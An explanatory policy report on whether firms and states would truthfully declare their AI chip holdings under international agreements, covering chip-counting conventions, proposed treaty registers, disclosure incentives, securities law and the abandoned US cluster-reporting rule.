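# Whether firms and states would truthfully declare their AI chip holdings

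## What a declaration of AI chip holdings contains and how it can be false

In a declaration of AI chip holdings, a firm or state formally reports how many AI chips it holds, of what types and usually at which sites. AI chips are processors specialised for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Building a leading AI model takes many thousands of these chips, and only a few companies design and manufacture them. This makes chips easier to count than the other inputs to AI, so most proposals for limiting or monitoring AI development rely on knowing who has them and where.

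Arms control agreements have often started with a similar count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties supplied inventories of their capital ships, and the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic arms. But a declaration is only a claim, and the party making it may have reasons to slightly distort it. How much it can distort depends on what the declaration contains and who has to file it.

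### Counting unlike chips

Definitions of an AI chip differ. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They define AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI computations, but say the term may include other hardware that someone could effectively repurpose. They acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. *Machine Learning Hardware*, by the research group Epoch AI, counts a GPU or TPU if somebody has trained a notable model on it or a major cloud company rents it out for machine learning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the criteria of US export controls, which are based on performance, performance density and whether the seller markets the chip for data centres.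 A high-end gaming card could meet one of these definitions but not another, so two honest firms with the same chips could declare different totals.

Even with an agreed list of chip types, the total number of chips means little, because one chip may do several times the work of another. Analysts therefore convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

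How much a chip counts for can depend on the number format used to measure its speed. Chips generally run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch AI compares speeds at 8 bits, whereas Scher and colleagues fix the H100 at 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format (FP16). Epoch AI points out that the choice of format usually makes no difference, because halving the length of the numbers tends to double the speed of any chip. But a chip that ran 8-bit work four times as fast as 16-bit work would count for twice as much under Epoch AI's convention as under FP16.

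Converting a chip holding into a single unit of computing power captures only the chips' rated speed, but memory and the links between chips matter too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A verifier (the state or body that checks a declaration) would therefore learn more from a list of chips by type than from a converted total, because it could do the conversion itself.

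### Why the first count matters most

The first full count under an agreement is the baseline inventory, against which a verifier checks all later changes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. In the paper's scheme, new chips enter the monitored stock directly from the factory, while most existing chips enter it when their holders declare them at the start of the agreement. Any remaining chips are hidden capacity, which someone has to find.

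If the tracking of new production works, the hidden stock cannot grow, so the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, at the start. But a chip left out of the baseline will not show up as missing a year later.

Scher and colleagues argue that old, unmonitored chips would still be dangerous after new chips far outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A secret stock big enough to train a forbidden model stays big enough, however many monitored chips are added. That seems right for an agreement with a fixed ceiling on training, like theirs. It is less convincing for an agreement that only aims to keep two rivals roughly level, because shares matter most there and the old stock's share could shrink quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that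 continued, today's chips would make up roughly a sixth of total capacity in two years.

### Three designs

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches a system of national chip accounts. Each state would tell an international organisation which cutting-edge AI chips exist, where they are, their technical specifications and their unique identifiers, and would keep this information up to date. It would report chip-making machines in the same way. Data-centre chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and facilities that destroy old chips, or in transit between them for a limited time. Baker uses the sketch to show that methods with a track record in nuclear arms control could check such accounts, and states that it is not a policy suggestion.

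The sketch is most useful for its list of ways to cheat. A state could declare its chip-making machines but understate their output, run extra machines at a declared factory, or build a secret one. It could divert chips from a data centre, a lorry, or the facility meant to melt them down. It could also keep undeclared chips among declared ones, or move them between rooms during an inspection.

Two years after that report, Baker and four co-authors moved much of the duty from states to organisations in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Under their scheme, anyone who owns or uses AI computing on a large scale, meaning thousands of high-end chips, confidentially declares the large clusters they own and what they do with the large clusters they use. The verifier then checks whether the declared uses took place as described and obeyed the rules, and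 looks for undeclared large-scale uses on known or hidden clusters. A registry of individual chips would make this easier, but the scheme could work without one.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is closer to an actual declaration form. It applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on tasks together. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers come to exactly 16, so they aren't covered, but three in one building are. Within 120 days, each state must gather all its covered clusters into declared facilities and send the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and interconnects, with serial numbers where available. It must update the register at least every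 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so a threshold at that level exempts nearly all private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size, at a realistic but optimistic pace, would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring of training runs would begin. It would need two years to reach 10^24, above which training would be illegal. Such a low threshold would require a great many owners to file declarations. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. Baker and colleagues' threshold, which is in the thousands, would require far fewer owners to file but would leave far more computing power legally undeclared.

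### Owner, host and tenant

The register in the draft treaty has no entry for a chip's owner. The registry that Scher and Thiergart describe would record both the owner and the location. This matters because the firm that owns a chip, the firm that houses it and the firm that uses it are often three separate companies. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) reports that most frontier AI developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models. Epoch AI estimates developers' computing use separately, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

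Suppose a British AI developer rents 20,000 H100s from an American hyperscaler (one of the few very large cloud companies, such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon, that own most AI chips). The hyperscaler keeps the chips in Norway, in a building owned by a local data-centre company. The hyperscaler has the invoices and the serial numbers. The building's owner knows how much power the halls draw, but perhaps not what is in the racks. The developer knows what it runs and how much capacity it pays for, but it may never learn which physical chips it used. It could truthfully tell a regulator that it owns no AI chips.

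The designs differ on who would report the chips in this case. Baker's accounts are organized by territory, so Norway would report them. Scher and colleagues make each state responsible for clusters "within their jurisdiction", which most naturally means Norway, although a lawyer might argue that an American company's property abroad also falls under American jurisdiction. Under Baker and colleagues' 2025 scheme, the hyperscaler would declare that it owns the cluster, and the developer would declare what it does there.

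A territorial count can therefore be true and still be a poor guide to who uses or controls the chips. Neither the British nor the American declaration would list any of these chips, although a British firm uses them and an American firm could switch them off. If one treaty counted by owner and another by territory, adding the two counts would include the same 20,000 chips twice. If Norway stayed outside the agreement, a purely territorial system would miss them. Baker and colleagues see this danger in any state outside the agreement that hosts large-scale computing, since it could misuse the chips itself or rent them to a party to the agreement. To address this, Scher and colleagues propose a presumption against selling AI chips to non-members.

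The most workable arrangement is probably for the owner to list the chips, the host to confirm their address, the tenant to report its use of them, and the state where they are located to take responsibility for the whole declaration. This overlap gives the verifier several accounts to compare and helps in assigning blame. Baker and colleagues suggest that when a cloud provider reports a customer's violation, the customer appears to be at fault, whereas a provider that should have noticed the violation and kept quiet looks complicit. They apply the same reasoning to governments and the firms in their territory.

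### Correct but incomplete

Baker and colleagues want the verifier to establish that declarations are both correct and complete. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose the hyperscaler lists 15,000 of its 20,000 chips in Norway, each with the right type, address and serial number. This declaration is correct but incomplete, and the 5,000 chips it omits are undeclared stock.

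The two failings call for different checks. In one kind of inspection that Baker describes, inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the declared list and ask to see the chips. At the Norwegian site, they would find every chip they asked for and could leave without learning of the other 5,000. Finding those means looking for unlisted chips, which could be in this building or anywhere else in the country.

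Completeness is the harder property to establish, and other checks depend on it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that the value of monitoring what declared chips do depends on how much of the total stock it covers, and that such monitoring cannot stop work in a secret data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes detecting undeclared sites, or "dark compute", as a critical challenge for agreements of this kind.

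A well-designed form can help a little by requiring a hyperscaler to certify that its list is complete. Leaving out 5,000 chips would then be a false statement as well as an omission.

### Shading the figures

A party that wants to mislead can usually do so without inventing a number, by omitting chips that the form does not clearly cover, such as spares in a warehouse, chips in transit or broken ones. Scher and colleagues close the gap for broken chips by treating a defective chip as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction.

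A declarer can understate its holdings by choosing which chips to count. Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are delivered and ready to install, and notes that they may take more time to come online. A firm in the middle of a large expansion could report a much lower figure by counting only the chips already running, and it could defend that figure if the form specified chips "in operation" or didn't specify which chips to count.

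A declaration can also overstate holdings. A firm might include chips it has ordered but not received, or rented chips that their owner has already counted. An inflated total leaves room to add undeclared chips later. If Norway's register showed 25,000 chips when only 20,000 existed, someone could bring in 5,000 from an undeclared source without changing the total. Requiring serial numbers is the obvious remedy, because the filer would have to present 5,000 chips that do not exist.

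A holder can also understate its holdings more subtly through classification, by arguing that its processors are not AI chips or by dividing a cluster into lots of 16. Scher and colleagues prohibit splitting clusters to escape the rules and rotating chips between sites to defeat monitoring, but an inspector would still have to show that two neighbouring rooms of servers form one cluster. Baker and colleagues treat chips at different sites as one cluster if a single entity controls them, though this invites disputes about subsidiaries. They also worry that a small breach in declared computing and another in undeclared computing could add up to a large one. They therefore propose a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the level that matters under the agreement.

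A state can also exploit delays in reporting without making a false statement. The draft treaty's 120 days give states time to take stock of their chips, but a dishonest state could use that time to move them. Scher and colleagues consider a staged alternative, with the largest data centres declared in the first ten days and smaller ones later, but concede that it might give states more opportunity to hide chips. After the initial declaration, a register can be up to 90 days out of date, though the duty to announce transfers limits how inaccurate it becomes.

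Refusal to declare is the easiest of these failings to detect. Baker and colleagues note that verifiers could presume a serious violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a breach. A party with something to hide would then do better to file a plausible but incomplete declaration than to file nothing.

### Whether anyone has to file one

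As of December 2026, no treaty appears to oblige states to declare their AI chips, and no state appears to publicly require a full inventory from the firms on its territory. The evidence for this is indirect, and the latest dates from September. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of existing AI chips apart from public estimates. A year later, Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not yet exist. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, still place international agreements on AI in the future and focus on checking where exported chips are, who has them and what they do. A government could, however, keep a compulsory register without disclosing that it exists.

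The proposal now under consideration in the United States is narrower than a declaration of chip holdings. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* observes that Nvidia offers customers a location-monitoring service, but that there is no mandatory, standardised requirement to use one. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to verify where their chips are. It would not produce a national inventory, because companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill. Public totals therefore depend on what companies choose to disclose and what outsiders can infer from it. In most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, the top of the 90% confidence interval is about twice the bottom.

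## Why firms publish or withhold their chip counts

The information firms voluntarily publish about their chips gives a first idea of how they would treat a request for a formal declaration. Outsiders estimate what firms don't publish, mostly from sales figures and power capacity.

### What outsiders can work out

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides estimates of total chip sales among the companies that bought the chips. It finds that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone held roughly a quarter of the world total, or about 5 million H100-equivalents measured in 8-bit operations. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

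Most of these figures start from Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually about half. Epoch AI splits that half between the companies using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the split against each company's spending on buildings and equipment, which can lead it to adjust the numbers. For example, analysts' estimates for 2024 put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that share had stayed constant, the proportion of Meta's spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, which seemed unlikely during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%.

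Epoch AI shows its uncertainty by running the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges and reporting the middle 90% of the results. For Google's own TPUs, that range is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI warns that the ranking can be clear even when two ranges overlap. For example, if Nvidia sold more chips in total than Epoch AI thinks, every buyer's figure would rise together.

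Epoch AI can also name only a few owners beyond the hyperscalers, which own about 60% of Nvidia computing power. These include xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) and CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI). Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown for the owners of roughly a quarter of Nvidia capacity, who include dozens of smaller neoclouds, companies that buy chips for their own use, and research bodies such as the American national laboratories. Smuggling is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI thinks that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls.

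A second dataset covers the AI developers that use the chips, whoever owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, again in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
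| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has directly disclosed its capacity over several years. It gave the figures in electrical power, with about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Yet SpaceXAI has the narrowest range, probably because most of its chips sit in two very large data centres near Memphis that outsiders can study. Google DeepMind and Meta have the widest ranges proportionally, because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips between their AI labs, their other products and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

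A firm's power capacity is only a rough guide to how many chips it has. On the consumption figures that Epoch AI uses, a gigawatt of computing equipment could mean about 680,000 H100s or about 440,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s. A firm can therefore publish a true and impressive number of gigawatts while leaving its chip count uncertain by hundreds of thousands.

### What firms publish themselves

Many developers do not even name the kind of chip they use. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. They searched each model's description page, code repository and any linked paper for traces of training hardware, using a classifier that passed doubtful cases to a language model. They found none for at least 40% of the models. Their breakdown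 of 3,876 models lists 1,581 under Nvidia chips.

This figure is weak evidence of secrecy, because many popular models come from academics or small teams who may never have thought to mention their hardware. However, the search also counted too much as disclosure, since it treated any reference to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as a sign of Nvidia training. The study also covers types of chip, so a developer could count as disclosing without revealing how many it has. The large closed developers offer better evidence of deliberate silence. According to Ríos and colleagues, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses which hardware trained which model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has not mentioned Huawei chips in its technical reports, despite wide reporting that it trains on them.

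Firms occasionally publish actual chip counts, usually when doing so helps them. In January 2024 Meta announced that it planned to have the equivalent of 600,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's generation) by the end of the year, but Epoch AI notes that Meta never confirmed whether it reached that number. Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025, without explaining how it converted the figure. Anthropic described Project Rainier, a cluster that Amazon built for it, as having "hundreds of thousands" of chips, and in a 2026 announcement said it used over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. That count is true, but Trainium2 is slower than the H100, so a million of them come to about 650,000 H100-equivalents at the manufacturers' rated 8-bit speeds.

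When CoreWeave prepared to sell shares in March 2025, it disclosed that it had ended 2024 with 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity. During 2025 it updated the capacity figure every quarter, but not the number of GPUs. Epoch AI could still estimate that CoreWeave had about 520,000 GPUs by the end of 2025, because the earlier filing had shown how much power each chip and its supporting equipment drew.

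Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026, gives detailed financial figures on the company's computing. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that most of that spending went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. The company runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. By the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun.

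The filing also gives amounts by supplier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists about $161 billion in five-year leases for Google TPU systems through the chip company Broadcom, and about $115 billion with Google Cloud. Parekh puts the total commitments at about $800 billion, whereas Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts them at $542 billion to $567 billion. Global Data Center Hub explains that the categories overlap, and Anthropic left its own total blank for a later amendment. To convert these sums into a number of chips, a reader would have to guess at prices and at how much of the money pays for buildings, electricity and service. Even a filing of more than 300 pages, written under the threat of lawsuits, therefore falls far short of the register that a treaty would need.

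### Reasons to keep the number private

A buyer that reveals how many chips it has also reveals how many it still needs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, but they also compete with it, invest in it and buy its products. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, Forlini reports, that these suppliers may "gain insight" into its computing requirements and use it in their own strategies. Suppose Anthropic wants more Trainium chips from Amazon. If Amazon knew exactly how much TPU capacity Anthropic would have by the spring, it would know how long Anthropic could wait for a better price. Each supplier already knows how much it provides, so a public total would let it work out how much Anthropic has from other sources.

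That motive is real, but it can't justify much secrecy at a company that already admits to a shortage. In the same prospectus, Anthropic tells suppliers that demand for its products exceeds its available computing power, and that it has underestimated its needs before. Size can also help a buyer. Epoch AI cites an industry estimate that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less than some neoclouds for Nvidia servers. Bargaining therefore gives a developer that rents its chips and is running short more reason to stay silent than it gives Google, which designs its own.

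Rivals can infer a firm's product plans from its chip inventory. A firm that suddenly connects 200,000 new chips at one site may be preparing to train a larger model, while one that spreads the same number over several regions is more likely to be expecting customers. The timing of orders is even more revealing. Anthropic secures computing power 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub, so its orders indicate what it will be able to do more than a year ahead. Such figures become less sensitive with age. A total for last December is of little use to a competitor planning next summer's release, especially as competitors already make their own estimates. OpenAI, for example, gave investors a document projecting that Anthropic would have seven to eight gigawatts before the end of 2027, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites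 deals, $30B*. Rivals would learn much more from a current register of chips by type and site than from an annual total.

Cloud companies also have customers to protect. If a single tenant fills a data centre, the building's chip count is effectively the tenant's, and their contract will often forbid the host to publish it. Such contracts usually allow disclosures that the law requires, so they better explain why a host does not volunteer the figure than why it would refuse to file a compulsory return. They also cannot keep a deal secret when the other party is required to disclose it. In May 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the prospectus for SpaceX's planned share sale, which revealed that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for access to its data centres, and that either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. This was five months before Anthropic's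 own prospectus.

Security is a narrower reason for firms to withhold their chip counts. A list of addresses with the number of chips at each would help a thief or a saboteur. At the $30,000 to $40,000 or more per GPU that Epoch AI assumes, a storeroom with 5,000 spare chips holds at least $150 million of goods that fit in a few lorries. But the largest data centres are already conspicuous, and Epoch AI publishes the locations of many of them. Security is a good reason to withhold floor plans, delivery dates and the addresses of small stores, but a poor reason to withhold a company-wide total, which would not reveal where the chips are.

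### Who likes a large number

Investors are the most obvious audience for a firm's boasts about its computing capacity. In a document that Blockport described, OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts for 2025, three times its capacity a year earlier. Anthropic, which like OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, reported 1.4 gigawatts and pointed to new deals with Google, Broadcom and CoreWeave. By October, Parekh was reporting a path for Anthropic from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028, well above what OpenAI had projected for Anthropic. A firm has more to lose by keeping quiet when a competitor is telling investors that the firm is small.

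Investors seem to care more about future capacity than about chips already in place. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst wanted the prospectus to show how much of the capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under contract, how much was under construction and when it would have power. This interest helps explain why so many announcements are about planned gigawatts. Such announcements are poor evidence for a baseline inventory, because the chips may not be working until years after a lease is signed. Lenders, who sometimes take chips as collateral, can privately ask for an exact list, which the public does not see.

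Customers want to know that a provider will have enough capacity to serve them. When Anthropic announced that it would use more of Google's TPUs, it told customers that the added capacity would let it meet their growing demand. When it later announced a computing deal with Google and Broadcom, it also said that the number of business customers spending over $1 million a year had doubled to more than 1,000 in under two months. An approximate chip count is enough for this purpose, since no customer needs to know whether a provider has 1.1 or 1.2 million chips.

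The need to recruit researchers probably also affects whether firms publish their chip counts, though the evidence is thinner. Researchers need chips for experiments, and Ríos and colleagues cite a 2026 *Los Angeles Times* article on a shortage of computing power that was driving researchers to leave Google. Google is nonetheless the largest chip owner in Epoch AI's data. A recruit would presumably want to know how many chips each research team gets, which a company-wide total doesn't show.

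### Why silence unravels, and what stops it

If a large chip count attracts investors, they can reasonably suspect that a firm that doesn't publish its count has a small one. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyzed the effects of this kind of suspicion. In their models, a seller knows how good its product is and can stay silent but cannot lie, for instance because buyers can check the claim later and punish a false one. Sellers of the best products disclose their quality. Buyers then lower their opinion of every seller still silent, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst.

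Suppose five firms hold 100,000, 200,000, 300,000, 400,000 and 500,000 chips. Investors know these five numbers but not which firm has which. They value a firm that proves its count at that count, and each silent firm at the average count of all the silent firms. Each row of the table shows how much the valuation of the largest firm still silent would rise, measured in chips, if it proved its count.

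| Firms still silent | Average of the silent | Gain from speaking at no cost | Gain if speaking costs 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 300,000 | 200,000 | 125,000 |
| 100,000 to 400,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 | 75,000 |
| 100,000 to 300,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| 100,000 and 200,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 | −25,000 |
| 100,000 only | 100,000 | 0 | −75,000 |

When disclosure is free, the firm with 500,000 chips discloses first, because investors would otherwise treat it as having 300,000, the average for all five firms. The average for the remaining firms then falls to 250,000, so the firm with 400,000 discloses next, and the process continues down to the smallest firm. Only the smallest firm gains nothing by disclosing, and by then investors can infer its count because every other firm has disclosed. Investors learn all five counts even though no law requires firms to disclose them.

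*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) added a cost of disclosure, such as the harm a firm suffers when competitors learn something useful. Suppose that cost equals the value of 75,000 chips. The three largest firms still disclose their counts. The firm with 200,000 chips would be valued at only 125,000 after the cost of disclosing, so it does better by staying silent and being valued at 150,000. The firm with 100,000 also stays silent, and investors overvalue it by half because they can't tell which of the two has bad news and which has middling news that isn't worth the cost of disclosing.

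Exactly two firms stay silent at any disclosure cost between 50,000 and 100,000 chips. Above 100,000 the middle firm also stays silent, and above 200,000 no firm discloses its count. The secrecy motives described earlier can therefore keep a firm silent if they outweigh the gap between its real count and the average count that investors assume for silent firms, even if they don't outweigh the whole benefit of a good reputation. That gap is small for a firm near the bottom.

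The model only partly fits the AI industry. It predicts that the largest holder should be the keenest to disclose its chip count, yet Epoch AI has to infer Google's from suppliers' revenue and analysts' estimates, while much smaller holders such as Tesla and CoreWeave have published theirs. Google's shareholders can already see its profits, so they may learn little from a chip count. Investors may learn more from the chip count of a developer that is about to sell shares to the public. One firm's disclosures can also make it harder for another to stay silent. PitchBook (2026) expected the profit margin in Anthropic's prospectus to become the benchmark for pricing OpenAI's share offering, and disclosures of computing power could become a benchmark in the same way.

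The model also assumes that investors know each firm has a chip count to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that some firms may still withhold information when disclosure costs nothing, if investors think a firm may not have the information. A developer that rents capacity from four suppliers might plausibly say that it cannot count the physical chips behind its contracts, but this would be much less plausible from a company that owns its chips and has to insure them.

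Firms can also choose how much detail to publish. Disclosing more detail carries more risk for a firm, so it can publish a total in gigawatts to impress investors while withholding details that would help competitors. Voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to produce rounded totals long before it produces a list of chip types and sites.

### When a large count brings regulation

Everything so far assumes that firms want to look large. Suppose instead that the same five firms face a rule whose burden grows with the number of chips, and that officials treat each silent firm as holding the average of the silent firms' counts. The firm with 100,000 chips gains most by proving its count, because officials would otherwise treat it as having 300,000. Once it has done so, the average of the others rises to 350,000, and the firm with 200,000 also wants to prove its count. If disclosure is free,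 the remaining firms follow in order of size until only the largest is left, and it gains nothing by disclosing.

With the cost of 75,000 restored, disclosure again stops early. The firm with 300,000 chips still declares, because its count plus the cost is 375,000, less than the average of 400,000 for the three largest firms. The firm with 400,000 stays silent, because declaring would bring its total to 475,000, while silence would group it with the firm with 500,000, for an average of 450,000. The two largest firms therefore declare nothing, and a voluntary register would list only the three smallest, which a regulator has least reason to worry about.

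Officials could change this by assuming the worst. If they treated every silent firm as holding 500,000 chips, the firm with 400,000 would find it worthwhile to disclose its count, and the only firm still silent would be identifiable as the largest holder. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that verifiers could presume a serious violation when a party refuses to cooperate. But this approach depends on firms declaring truthfully. If the firm with 500,000 chips could declare 100,000 with little chance of being caught, the presumption would only replace silence with lies.

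In practice, investors and officials both see a firm's public chip count. Suppose each chip that investors believe in adds $10,000 to the firm's value, and each chip that officials believe in costs it $4,000 in fees and restrictions. The firm still wants to publish a high count. If the regulatory cost rises to $12,000 per chip, it wants to publish a low one, even though it has the same chips. Export controls have already produced an extreme case, since a Chinese company that publicly counted its smuggled Nvidia chips would be publishing evidence of a breach. Reporting to officials in confidence would let a firm answer the two audiences separately, but it would also make it easier to tell them different things.

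The chip counts that firms publicize today are limited evidence of what they would declare under a treaty, because a high count now brings in money and creates few obligations. A firm that rounds up for investors could round down for a treaty body, acting in its own interest both times.

### What liability for misleading investors deters

The unravelling argument holds only if something keeps firms' statements true. For firms that sell shares in the United States, that is mainly the threat of being sued or prosecuted. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not check the figures itself, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus, carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged its accuracy. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the shares can sue if a registration statement contained a false statement about something important, or left out something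 needed to keep it from being misleading. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. For statements elsewhere, such as in a press release, investors who sue for fraud generally have to show that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless.

A company that told investors it had 500,000 working chips when 200,000 of them were still on order would risk a great deal of money, and so would the banks that sold its shares. This gives a company a strong reason not to overstate its chip count, and it makes the exact figures in a prospectus, such as CoreWeave's 250,000 GPUs, among the most trustworthy public counts.

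The law does much less about silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the main anti-fraud rule to sue a company just for saying nothing on a subject, although they can still sue over a half-truth. CoreWeave could switch from reporting GPUs to reporting megawatts without misleading anyone. Loose praise such as "one of the largest compute clusters in the world" is also hard to sue over. Forecasts with proper warnings have some legal protection, though not in a company's initial public offering.

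A more serious weakness for arms control is that investor law covers only errors large enough to matter to an investor. Accountants often use 5% as a first test of whether an error matters, although the SEC's staff warned in 1999 against relying on it alone. Five per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic is about 60,000 H100-equivalents. An omission of 5,000 would be less than half of one per cent and would probably not matter to shareholders. But it would be more than 300 times the 16 H100-equivalents at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty begins to apply.

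The threat of lawsuits deters firms from overstating their chip counts more than from understating them, but a treaty that limits computing power is most vulnerable to understatement. Someone who buys shares in a company with more chips than it admitted has usually lost nothing, so few people would have both a reason to sue over an understatement and the means to discover it. The threat also has little effect on a firm that raises no money from American investors, and none on a government that hides its own chips.

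## What the law can make firms report

Securities law does little to stop a company from understating its chip count. A law requiring firms to report their chips to a government department could make understating the number an offence. The United States drafted such a rule in 2024 but never brought it into force.

### The attempt to register large clusters

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". The reports had to give each cluster's location and total computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, exchanged data at over 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

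Reaching the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s, at 990 trillion operations per second each. The order did not fix a number format, and an H100 runs 8-bit work about twice as fast, so a strict official could have argued that 51,000 were enough. Both figures are thousands of times higher than the threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calculated in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) that a cluster at the order's threshold could carry out 10^26 operations in 11 days, and the order required developers to report training runs of that size. The institute suggested that 10^19 might be a better threshold, since a cluster of that size would need roughly a quarter of a year. Both times assume chips running at their theoretical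 maximum, so real training runs would take longer.

The Commerce Department began with a mandatory survey in January 2024. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a law firm's note, reports that major developers and computing providers had answered it by the time the department proposed a permanent rule that September. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, issued the proposal (Federal Register, 2024). Firms above the thresholds would have emailed BIS every quarter about the training runs and clusters they planned for the next six months, then had 30 days to answer its follow-up questions. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

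Under the proposal, a firm that had filed once but had nothing further to report would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. To hide a new cluster during that time, the firm would have had to make a false statement rather than just stay silent.

The draft was less useful than the order for building a baseline inventory. The order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, whereas the draft's operative text covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. Under a literal reading, a company that already had 150,000 linked H100s and wasn't expanding wouldn't have had to notify BIS. BIS probably didn't intend this, because its introduction to the draft mentions companies that had already developed clusters. The draft's list of topics for follow-up questions also left out the location and size of clusters, although BIS could have asked about them anyway.

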